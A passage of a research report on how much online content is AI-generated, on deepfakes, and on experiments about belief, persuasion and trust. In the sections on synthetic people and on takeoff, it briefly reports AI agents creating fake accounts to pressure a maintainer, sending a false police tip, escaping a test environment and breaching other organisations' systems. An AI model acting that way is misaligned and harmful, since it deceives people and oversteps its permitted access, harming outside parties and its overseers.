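To correct a count, researchers need the detector's false-alarm rate, f, and its hit rate, h. The true share of AI pages is then:

(share flagged − f) / (h − f)

Visokay and colleagues found that the free Pangram model wrongly flags about 4.5% of English pages and catches about 72% of AI text in a standard test. The table shows the estimated share of pages that are AI text if such a detector flags 20% of pages, and how that estimate changes if either rate is wrong.

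| Assumption | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Corrected share of AI pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as measured | 4.5% | 72% | 23% |
| More false alarms | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| More missed AI text | 4.5% | 50% | 34% |

A detector's false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure on pages from before 2022, because almost nobody published AI text then and nearly every flag is a mistake. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages. But false alarms vary with the kind of page. The free model flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

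Nobody has an equivalent collection of pages from 2026 with known authors, so an increase in flags could mean either that AI text has become more common or that the detector is making more mistakes. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Most variations on that assumption give estimates between 22% and 24%. When they let the false-alarm rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Their published margin, 22.9% to 24.4%, is therefore too narrow.

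A second detector, Binoculars, gives the estimate little support. It flags text that is unusually predictable to language models, and it caught between 34% and 73% of the AI text in tests. On recent web pages, it flagged only 8% to 13% of those that Pangram flagged. Either Binoculars works far worse on real pages than in tests, or many of Pangram's flags are wrong. In the paper's model, most of the gap comes from Binoculars missing AI text on real pages.

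Dolezal and colleagues and Bestvater and colleagues also used versions of Pangram, so the agreement between their figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Graphite offers a more independent check, because its other two detectors, Copyleaks and GPTZero, showed a similar trend. Correcting for the error rates Graphite measured, all below 2% on average, barely changes its estimate of 50%. But Graphite measured how often the detectors miss AI text using unedited articles from three chatbots. If the detectors miss a fifth of the AI articles that people publish, the true share is about 62%.

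### What readers find

AI text makes up a smaller share of what readers encounter than of what publishers produce. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that only 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search were AI-generated. Some ranking articles may go unread, but few people find articles that don't rank.

AI text was also less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites that many other well-linked sites link to. In the group with the highest scores, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the group with the lowest scores, which includes hair salons, roofing contractors and dog walkers. Someone who clicked on links at random would spend about 30% of the time in the highest-scoring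 group, which holds only about 4% of pages. Combining these figures with the ranges for the groups in between suggests that roughly 16% to 21% of the pages this person visited would contain AI text, compared with 24% of all pages.

People don't click at random, and they spend much of their time in apps that Common Crawl cannot reach. But the direction is probably right for the open web, where most of the growth has come from small sites. Government and university sites, which people often use to check claims, had AI text on only about 6% of their pages.

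Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of AI text in a month and the rate of false statements. They did find that pages became more similar in meaning and more cheerful. Their accuracy test was weak because, with only 33 monthly samples, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.34 to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest rise in falsehoods. It also could not measure the damage from a single important falsehood that millions of people read.

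### Social media posts and short video

Social media estimates are older and less reliable. Posts are often too short for detectors, and the free Pangram model needs at least 50 words. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an analysis of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024, which classed about 2.5% as AI-generated. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human posts would produce most of that figure. However, the period begins ten months before ChatGPT's release, so the average understates the share at the end. The same detection method gave about 40% for Medium and Quora, where people write longer pieces, but neither figure is a good guide to late 2026.

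*Machines in the Crowd?* cites an estimate that fewer than 0.5% of image posts on Reddit were AI-generated through late 2023, but the estimate relies on users having noticed and reported them. In newer research described by UC Davis, Cuihua Shen and colleagues studied more than 28,000 AI images from Instagram and found that even the most photorealistic tended to contain impossible anatomy, behaviour or settings. Such flaws help explain why much synthetic content deceives nobody, but a collection of known AI images probably leaves out those that passed as photographs.

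AI-generated short videos are harder still to count, since no public archive comparable to Common Crawl covers the feeds. In late 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown, or 21%, as AI-generated. This measures how much AI video a platform shows people, but only for one account with no viewing history, and an established user's feed could be very different. Platforms' own labels would not give a better count, since they miss most AI posts.

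### Music on Deezer

The French music service Deezer publishes figures for both uploads and listening, so it is the clearest example of the gap between them. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by June 2026, and on peak days they made up more than half of all uploads. The company gave the same daily figure in October.

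The trend comes from earlier releases. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) covers September 2025, and Deezer (2025) updated the count that November. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* followed in April 2026. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
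|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | about 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 or fewer on those days |

Uploads of AI music tripled in nine months, while uploads of other music changed much less. AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and this share overstates human listening because fraudsters program bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If 85% of AI streams are still fraudulent, people listening to AI music account for 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

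Part of the gap exists because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners rarely come across them by accident. AI tracks would probably get a larger share of listening on a service that promoted them like any others. Most new music by people also finds few listeners, since it competes with decades of older songs.

Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. With 90,000 tracks of each kind in a day, it would miss about 180 and wrongly flag fewer than nine. Those errors are too small to matter, but the stated rates may not hold for unfamiliar generators. The team led by Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, who discussed the tool with Michigan Public (2025), has acknowledged that it recognises songs only from certain generators and that uploaders can get around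 it. Deezer says it has since improved on this. If a tenth of the tracks classed as human-made on a peak day were AI-generated, the AI share of uploads would be about 55% instead of 50%.

It is less clear how many listeners mistake AI music for human music. In a survey that Ipsos conducted for Deezer in October 2025, 97% of 9,000 adults in eight countries could not tell two AI songs from one real one. Someone who guessed separately about each song would get all three right one time in eight. If passing required getting all three right, the 3% who passed is far below what guessing would produce, so listeners must have been taking AI songs for human ones. Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects, and the usual victims there are musicians, because fraudulent streams by bots can dilute their royalties. Deezer tries to prevent this by excluding those streams from payment.

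### Is half of what people watch fake?

CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026) reports a far higher estimate from Hany Farid, the digital forensics expert who co-wrote the voice-clone study. He estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake.

None of the measurements above supports that figure. Graphite's 50% seems to match it, but Graphite counted new articles whether or not anyone read them, and an AI-written article may be accurate. The figures closer to what people view are 14% for Google's results, 21% for one new YouTube account and 1% to 3% for Deezer's streams, and these also count all synthetic content, whether or not it is false.

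Farid could still be right if "fake" includes staged scenes, old footage with a new caption and ordinary photo editing, which AI detectors are not built to count. He could also be right if "widely viewed" means the most popular posts about a breaking story, where forgers have the most to gain. But forensic experts mostly examine material that someone already doubts, so their experience is a poor guide to an ordinary feed, and his estimate is best treated as an informed impression. To test it, investigators would need to take a random sample of items from several platforms, weighted by views, and trace each item to its source. A sample of 1,000 items would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, if the investigators could determine whether every item was fake.

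### A missile, an election advertisement and a prize story

In February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. CBS reports that President Trump initially suggested the missile might have been someone else's, calling the Tomahawk "very generic" and saying the matter was under investigation. Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American.

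A government at war has an obvious motive to fabricate such a video, so its word alone was weak evidence. Investigators can check such footage against other sources by comparing the buildings with satellite images, the weapon's shape with known photographs, and the time with other witnesses' recordings. Even a genuine video of the impact doesn't show who launched the missile, so investigators also need other facts, such as which countries own Tomahawks. The United States has sold them to a few allies, including Britain and Australia, but not to Iran. By October, CBS was calling the weapon a Tomahawk without qualification. Trump had questioned whose missile it was, not whether it was a Tomahawk, and he could do that without calling any recording fake.

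In October 2025, during the campaign for the 2026 US midterm elections, the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted an advertisement in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words about the government shutdown, but in an interview with the news outlet Punchbowl News. This was quick to verify because the committee posted the advertisement under its own name with a small AI label, and anyone could look up the interview. A viewer who missed the label would still have believed that they had watched Schumer speak. Calling the advertisement simply "true" or "false" would have left out that it put a real quotation in a fabricated video.

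Less official fakes also spread before the vote. In August, *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (Veltman, 2026) reported on fake clips of Jimmy Kimmel, Jon Stewart and other late-night television hosts. Such clips are easier to make than other celebrity deepfakes and may be more disruptive. That is plausible, since a host usually sits at the same desk and viewers expect jokes and opinions about politics. A doubtful viewer can compare a clip with the broadcaster's recording of the episode, but most people who see it in a feed probably won't.

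Some disputes over whether a text is AI-generated remain open because nobody has an independent record of how it was written. Visokay and colleagues describe one over the Caine Prize for African Writing. Days after the award in October 2026, the organisers placed the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The writer denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the paper appeared. A detector's result is weak grounds for accusing a writer, particularly when the journalist may have tested the story because it already seemed suspicious. Dated drafts would be better evidence, though an innocent writer may not have kept any.

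### Synthetic people

An account can be fake even if everything it posts is true. Measurements of automated activity provide little information about such accounts. The security company Imperva estimated that bots generated 51% of web traffic in 2024, but most of these bots collect pages, test passwords or buy tickets rather than pose as people in conversations.

An unauthorised experiment gives better evidence of what AI personas can do. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview for about four months in 2024 and 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. In theory, users could detect the accounts more easily because they had ample time and many comments to examine, but they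 had no particular reason to look.

AI agents can also invent people or events without anyone planning a deception. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, in a July 2026 test, an Anthropic model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Anthropic disclosed that another of its models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website the same month, and that the incident took two months to detect and report. The tip did no known damage, mainly because the site had marked it as spam. Neither case shows how common such behaviour is.

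### Fakes that nobody counts

Fakes are documented only after someone exposes them. The cases above involve a head of state, a Senate leader and a literary prize, so journalists had good reason to investigate. A cloned voice that persuades one grandmother to send money may never be reported publicly. Documented cases therefore overrepresent famous people and failed or short-lived deceptions.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many fakes they have missed by comparing two searches. Suppose one team of fact-checkers finds 100 fakes, another finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's fakes. If it also found 40% of all fakes, its 80 are part of a total of 200, and 60 of those appear on neither list.

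The calculation works only if the teams' errors are independent. A fake good enough to fool one team is more likely to fool the other, so the true total would be higher than 200. Counts of AI text have the same problem. Visokay and colleagues found in tests that Pangram and Binoculars tended to miss the same AI passages, which by itself would make their estimate too low.

Better fakes could also make the problem look smaller, because the number of confirmed cases might fall as more forgeries escape detection. Farid has said that deepfakes now evade tools he built himself, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Investigators can partly correct for this by checking a random sample of posts, including ones nobody has questioned, against independent sources. That is slow and expensive, and there may be no independent source for a private message or a clip from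 an unnamed road.

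## Experiments and surveys on belief and trust

Even a complete count of the fakes online would not show how many people believe them. If an AI-generated clip shows a mayor warning that the tap water is unsafe, one resident can take the footage for real and still assume that the mayor is wrong, while another can know that the clip is fake and buy bottled water anyway. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, in *Beyond Credibility*, point out that researchers often measure only how credible people find a manipulated video, which misses the mistaken beliefs and changed attitudes it can cause.

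People can accept something untrue (false belief) or reject something true (false doubt). Someone who doubts every video is no better at distinguishing real from fake than someone who believes every video. A remedy for false belief can also increase false doubt, so researchers have to measure both.

### False memories and lasting impressions

An altered picture can change what people remember even when they have already seen the original. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images, then gave them an unrelated task. Each participant then saw one of four versions of the same images. In some edited versions, AI had added soldiers to a scene or removed visible effects of climate change. Finally, the researchers tested what participants remembered of the originals.

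| What each group of 50 saw the second time | False recollections |
|---|---|
| The original images | 18.9% |
| AI videos made from the originals | 23.7% |
| AI-edited images | 31.4% |
| AI videos made from the edited images | 38.7% |

People who saw the originals twice still made many mistakes, and the edited videos roughly doubled that error rate. The videos also made people about 19% more confident in their false memories. Edits to the people in a picture caused the most errors, at 45.3% in the group that saw edited videos.

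These were memories of unfamiliar pictures from earlier in the same experiment, and memories of one's own wedding are probably harder to change. But in an experiment from before generative AI, researchers showed participants a doctored photograph of a childhood event that never happened and guided them through imagining it in three interviews. Half the participants came to remember the event, at least partly. AI makes such doctoring much easier, and some phones now do it as a convenience, for example by combining the best parts of several shots.

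In earlier research, people were no more likely to report false memories after watching a political deepfake than after reading the same false story as text, so video may not be essential for creating them.

A fake can influence people who know that it is fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. The video affected the judgement even of participants who had read and believed a warning that it was fake. This is a problem for laws that rely on labels to counter the effect of deepfakes.

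Deepfakes may damage a politician's reputation only briefly. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes research in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among people who did not believe the videos. Fact-checks did not repair all of the harm, but most of it faded within a week. The harm could still matter if a deepfake appeared just before an election.

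### Persuasion by conversation

AI can also spread false beliefs without forging anything. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by about 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

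GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. The most effective strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as the models became more persuasive. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions by 15.9 points while making 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore encounter six or seven inaccurate claims in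 one conversation, with little chance to check them.

The false claims do not seem to be why people were persuaded. Telling one model to invent information increased its share of inaccurate claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims. An honest model could therefore be about as persuasive as a dishonest one, which is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that people cannot reliably judge whether a model's claims are true by how persuasive they are.

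A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues in advance. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Debaters who returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI, did not improve significantly.

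The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply rather than from special psychological insight. The advantage also extended to behaviour. In written conversations, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

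### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested for it with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real political scandal or watched a video of it. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation or the video was a deepfake. One version of the statement emphasised how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

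Both statements were effective against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Even supporters of the opposing party viewed the politician somewhat more favourably after a denial. The last experiment used a clearer question about belief, and the denials reduced from 44% to about 35% the share of people who thought the politician had made the remarks.

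The denials mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues tested each statement in two experiments and found no clear benefit in three of the four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, politicians who blamed their opponents gained support, but the researchers could not determine why. By then, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. But the midterm elections had also just taken place, which may have made people readier to side with their own party, and the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways.

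ChatGPT came out in the same month, and video generators have improved a lot since. A viewer who rejected the deepfake excuse in 2022 might find it plausible now. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) tested the excuse on 182 participants in Germany in early 2024. Each participant watched genuine footage of one of two US state politicians slurring their words and was told that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely claimed that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored a little over 4 when they lied and about 3 when they apologised.

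This result does not directly contradict the earlier ones for video, because those compared a denial with silence, while this study compared a denial with an apology. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the offence, so part of the gap comes from the harm done by admitting it. The mediation analysis supports this reading, since only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage from lying came through viewers' greater suspicion that the video was manipulated. A third group that read no statement would have shown how much of the rest was a real gain from lying.

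In the German study, participants were unsure whether a genuine video of one politician had been manipulated, even though he or she had not disputed it, which is more worrying than the study's main result. Participants rated the footage from 1 ("not manipulated") to 7 ("manipulated"), with 4 meaning undecided, and the average for this politician was 4.09 among people who had just read the apology. Perhaps slurred speech in a foreign language resembled a technical fault, but if viewers are this uncertain to begin with, someone who falsely claims that a real video is fake doesn't have to do much to make them doubt it.

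Rini's fear that recordings will stop deterring lies depends on officials expecting false denials to work. So far, there is good evidence that they work against written reports, but only suggestive evidence that they now work against video. If viewers readily believe video, a politician who truthfully calls a damaging clip a deepfake may not convince them.

### Warnings, labels and trust in news

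Public warnings about deepfakes often describe the danger without teaching people how to recognise a fake. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested such a warning on 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and Midjourney to fabricate political news, another watched a similar video about making art, and a third watched nothing. All three groups then judged eight news items, half of them genuine.

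People who had seen the video about political news called more items false, both genuine and fake. The effect was small, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 54%. Their d′, a measure of how well they told genuine items from fake ones, was 0.14, compared with 0.12 for people who had watched nothing, so the warning did not noticeably improve their judgement. Many wrote afterwards that they felt scared or no longer knew what to believe. The evidence for added doubt is weaker than it first appears because the analysis treated each person's eight answers as independent. When the researchers calculated one measure of bias per person, the groups did not differ significantly.

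Teaching people what to look for helps them recognise fake images, at least for a while. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,200 people in the United States. Participants who had no lesson recognised 61.3% of fake images. Those given written tips recognised 68.8%, and those given tips with example pictures recognised 74.3%. Two weeks later, there was no significant difference between people who had taken a lesson and people who had not.

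Geissler and colleagues concluded that the lessons did not damage trust in real images, but their tests of this were inconclusive. For the lesson with example pictures, the results were compatible with a change of up to nine percentage points in accuracy on real photographs. The same lesson improved accuracy on fakes by 13 points, but a nine-point drop on real photographs would cancel much of that benefit for someone who mostly sees real ones.

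Labels can also make people doubt accurate news. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people trusted headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article. As more newsrooms use AI for translation or editing, a label that doesn't explain what the AI did could discredit accurate reporting.

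Readers can lose trust in a newspaper and still keep reading it. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports a field experiment by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The team, which included a member of the newspaper's staff, showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell AI images from real ones. Their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, they were 1.1% more likely to have kept their subscriptions, which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations.

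The readers apparently valued a reliable source more once they realised how unreliable everything else might be. But they already had a respected newspaper to turn to, so the experiment cannot show how people without such a source would react. Those people might stop following the news.

Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found a fall in media trust after politicians' false denials. In the American experiments, trust was low even among people who had not read a denial, of whom only 23% to 33% said they trusted the media. The German experiment was too small to reliably detect effects below about 0.4 standard deviations, which is four times the fall among the newspaper's readers. All of these experiments also tested a single exposure, while most people have now heard such warnings for years.

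### Confidence and ability

Most Americans think they can recognise AI content. Verasight surveyed 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025 for *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* (2025). It found that 16% were very confident that they could tell whether AI had generated text, images or video, and 41% were somewhat confident, while 34% were not confident and 10% were unsure.

The 57% is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the scores of 51% to 54% from some of the experiments on unaided judgement, which are shares of answers. Whether the confident majority is mistaken depends on what they had in mind. People thinking of glossy AI portraits could be right, since participants in one experiment from the same summer identified 85% of portraits correctly, but those thinking of hand-picked images or ordinary prose would probably be overconfident. The survey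 asked about text, images and video together, so respondents may have based their answers on the easiest fakes they remembered, leaving out those they never realised were fake.

Confidence may also affect behaviour. People who trust their ability to spot fakes by eye have less reason to look up a clip's source, which is often more reliable than judging by appearance. A survey that asked people how sure they were about particular items and then scored their answers would be much more informative than a general question about confidence.

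### Demand, attention and reputation

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, because the quality and quantity of fakes were never the main constraints. People who want false stories can already find plenty for free. Most people consume very little of this material, and a small, vocal group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of it. Extra supply will change little unless demand rises too.

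Limited attention also reduces the effect of false stories, since AI does not give people more time to see them. Most people get their news from a few familiar outlets, so they would never see most of the improved fakes. AI can also help those outlets. Because people see far more reliable content than misinformation, AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for the benefit to misinformation to outweigh the benefit to reliable news. Politicians were already calling real recordings fake before generative AI, and whether they gain from doing so (the "liar's dividend") depends more on partisanship and prior trust than on technology.

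Several later results fit the sceptics' argument. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects had not occurred and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that people trusted fake news articles about equally whether AI or humans wrote them, but trusted anti-vaccine articles more when AI wrote them. The small effect of personalised arguments also supports the sceptics, as does the liar's dividend for written reports, since politicians could benefit from it without any deepfake technology.

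The evidence on attention is more mixed. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most synthetic images reached small audiences and came from accounts with few followers. But highly realistic fabrications, though rare, drew more engagement than most other political categories, so averages can hide the risk from a few convincing fakes. Engagement doesn't necessarily indicate belief, since some people may have commented only to say that an image was fake. *The Indistinguishability Threshold* (Loth, 2026) reports that people become worse at recognising AI-generated news as they judge more of it, so more fakes could do harm even if nobody seeks them out.

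The largest gap in the sceptical case is its treatment of conversation. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, because it was entirely speculative at the time. Since then, AI personas have posted on Reddit for months without being noticed, and Hackenburg and colleagues have found effects in their experiments much larger than those usually reported for political advertising.

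The effect of such conversations on public opinion still depends on how many people have them. Suppose a nine-minute conversation moves agreement by 9.4 points and 40% of that remains a month later. If a campaign persuades 1% of voters to have the conversation, average opinion after a month will have moved by only about 0.04 points. If it persuades a quarter of voters, average opinion will have moved by almost 1 point, which could matter in a close referendum. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to have long political discussions with AI outside a paid experiment. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and a company that gave its popular assistant a political slant would not have to compete for their attention.

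*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions to a fake recording, posted on Twitter in March 2024, in which Sudan's military leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly discussed an attack on civilians. Most people distrusted the post, mainly because it conflicted with their political views. The paper classed 37% of the reactions as distrust of the source and 15.1% as support for al-Burhan. Some people thought the recording was real but rejected the accompanying story. Those who dismissed the recording were right, but the same reasoning would have led them to dismiss a genuine one from the same account.

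The evidence that the sceptics mostly rely on also doesn't cover Sudan. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their data come largely from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. In a civil war, there may be no outlet that both sides trust, and few independent reporters who can reach the site of an alleged event.

Fraud weakens the argument from demand even in rich countries. A grandmother who answers a call from a clone of her grandson's voice was not looking for misinformation, and the fraudster needs only a few minutes of her attention. The caller seems to be someone she has trusted for decades, so the more convincing the clone, the more that trust helps the fraudster.

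## Predictions of what a takeoff would do to information online

Viewers already score close to chance when judging whether much AI content is real, so a takeoff that only made files more realistic would do little additional harm. Stronger AI could do more harm by corrupting what people use to check a file, such as other recordings, the history of the account that posted it and the signature attached to it. Stronger AI could also make those checks much faster and cheaper.

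### Forging the context as well as the file

Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) that isolated fakes are less dangerous than false contexts, in which forged evidence, invented people and automated conversations support one another. He divides such a context into four layers: content, identity, interaction and institutions. The institutions are the courts, banks, newsrooms and election offices that have to decide what evidence to accept. Ferrara's cases date from 2023 to 2025 and involve no takeoff, so applying the layers to far stronger AI goes beyond his evidence.

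At the content layer, stronger AI could make many fakes that agree with one another. An investigator who doubts the clip of the mayor and the poisoned tap water will look for other recordings of the same moment. A forger who supplies twenty phone videos from different positions has to keep the shadows, the order of speakers and the passing bus consistent in all of them. A much stronger system could do that, and could also fake worried posts from parents and a copy of the waterworks' page with alarming readings.

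In the earlier example of the minister and the bribe, forging the second source misleads the voter far more than perfecting the fake video does. If convincing fakes turn up 30% of the time when there was no bribe, a voter who sees the video should be 25% confident that the bribe happened, and an independent bank record raises that to 91%. If generators improve until fakes turn up 90% of the time, the video carries no information, but the bank record still leaves the voter 77% confident. If fakes stay at 30% but half of the forgers also supply a convincing bank record, a voter who sees both should be only about 28% confident, assuming that a real bribe leaves a record 60% of the time.

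Ferrara worries about manufactured "credible witnesses" at the identity layer, which are accounts that seem consistent over time and across platforms. In January 2024, Reddit users showed how to generate an invented person and a fake proof of identity. Stronger AI could run thousands of such personas for years, each with a job, friends and photographs that show them aging. Investigators could still pool an account's posts to look for statistical traces of AI, but they would need many more posts as the imitation improved.

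Even after a takeoff, AI could not give an account opened in 2027 a public history that began in 2019, because platforms record when accounts are opened. Old accounts would become more valuable as evidence of a real person, which would give forgers a stronger reason to steal them.

The interaction layer covers conversations in which AI adapts to the victim. Tricking people into handing over money or passwords used to take a lot of labour, because one caller could talk to only one victim at a time. An AI system could phone every employee of a company in an afternoon and use what it learned from each refusal in the next call. A more intelligent system may not be much more persuasive in each conversation, however. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over expert debaters came from volume, which cheap computing can provide without a takeoff. Even with a perfect voice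 clone, a scammer cannot answer calls to a number they do not control, so hanging up and calling the person back on a known number still works.

Institutions are vulnerable because they designed their procedures when certain kinds of proof were hard to fake. Ferrara gives the example of receipts. In 2025, companies reported more expense fraud using AI-generated receipts with logos, itemised purchases and signs of wear. In most of his cases, the fake enters at a "choke point" where staff habitually trust appearances, such as a payment approval. If every receipt needs a second check, honest employees also wait longer to be reimbursed. Ferrara calls such burdens an "epistemic tax".

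Much stronger AI might not need to fool the staff, because it could break into their systems. A false warning from the city's real account would deceive even residents who check that account. AI agents have already shown some of the necessary skill. In August, the German broadcaster DW reported that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had breached another organisation's systems. None of these agents was trying to spread a fake, but an intruder who gets into a newsroom's systems could publish under its name. The tools for provenance records also have weaknesses. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed that fabricated images can carry the signatures of phone cameras, and warned that AI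 is speeding up the discovery of the flaws that make this possible.

Ferrara chose his cases for their variety and good documentation, so they do not show how common such attacks are or whether the harm grows with AI's abilities. Most of the mechanisms he describes depend on fakes being cheap to make, and ordinary progress will lower that cost even without a takeoff. A takeoff would matter more for break-ins and for the mathematics behind digital signatures, where new attacks require more capable systems, not just cheaper ones.

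### AI and the signatures on provenance records

An AI generator that can imitate a video perfectly still doesn't help anyone forge a digital signature, so signatures seemed the defence that better AI threatened least. But in 2026, other AI systems became good at the mathematics that signatures depend on.

The first major result concerned HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard, though no camera or website relied on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Universiteit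 Leiden (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the standards process, and that one researcher who had been working on a similar attack thought only a modest step had been missing.

In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of forging signatures made with legacy 1024-bit keys in RSA, one of the oldest signature methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

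In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that tests of unreleased models had separately led researchers at each company to flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. These flaws are mathematical, so fixing a programming error will not remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to those standards. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions, including confirmation from UK officials that the discovery exists.

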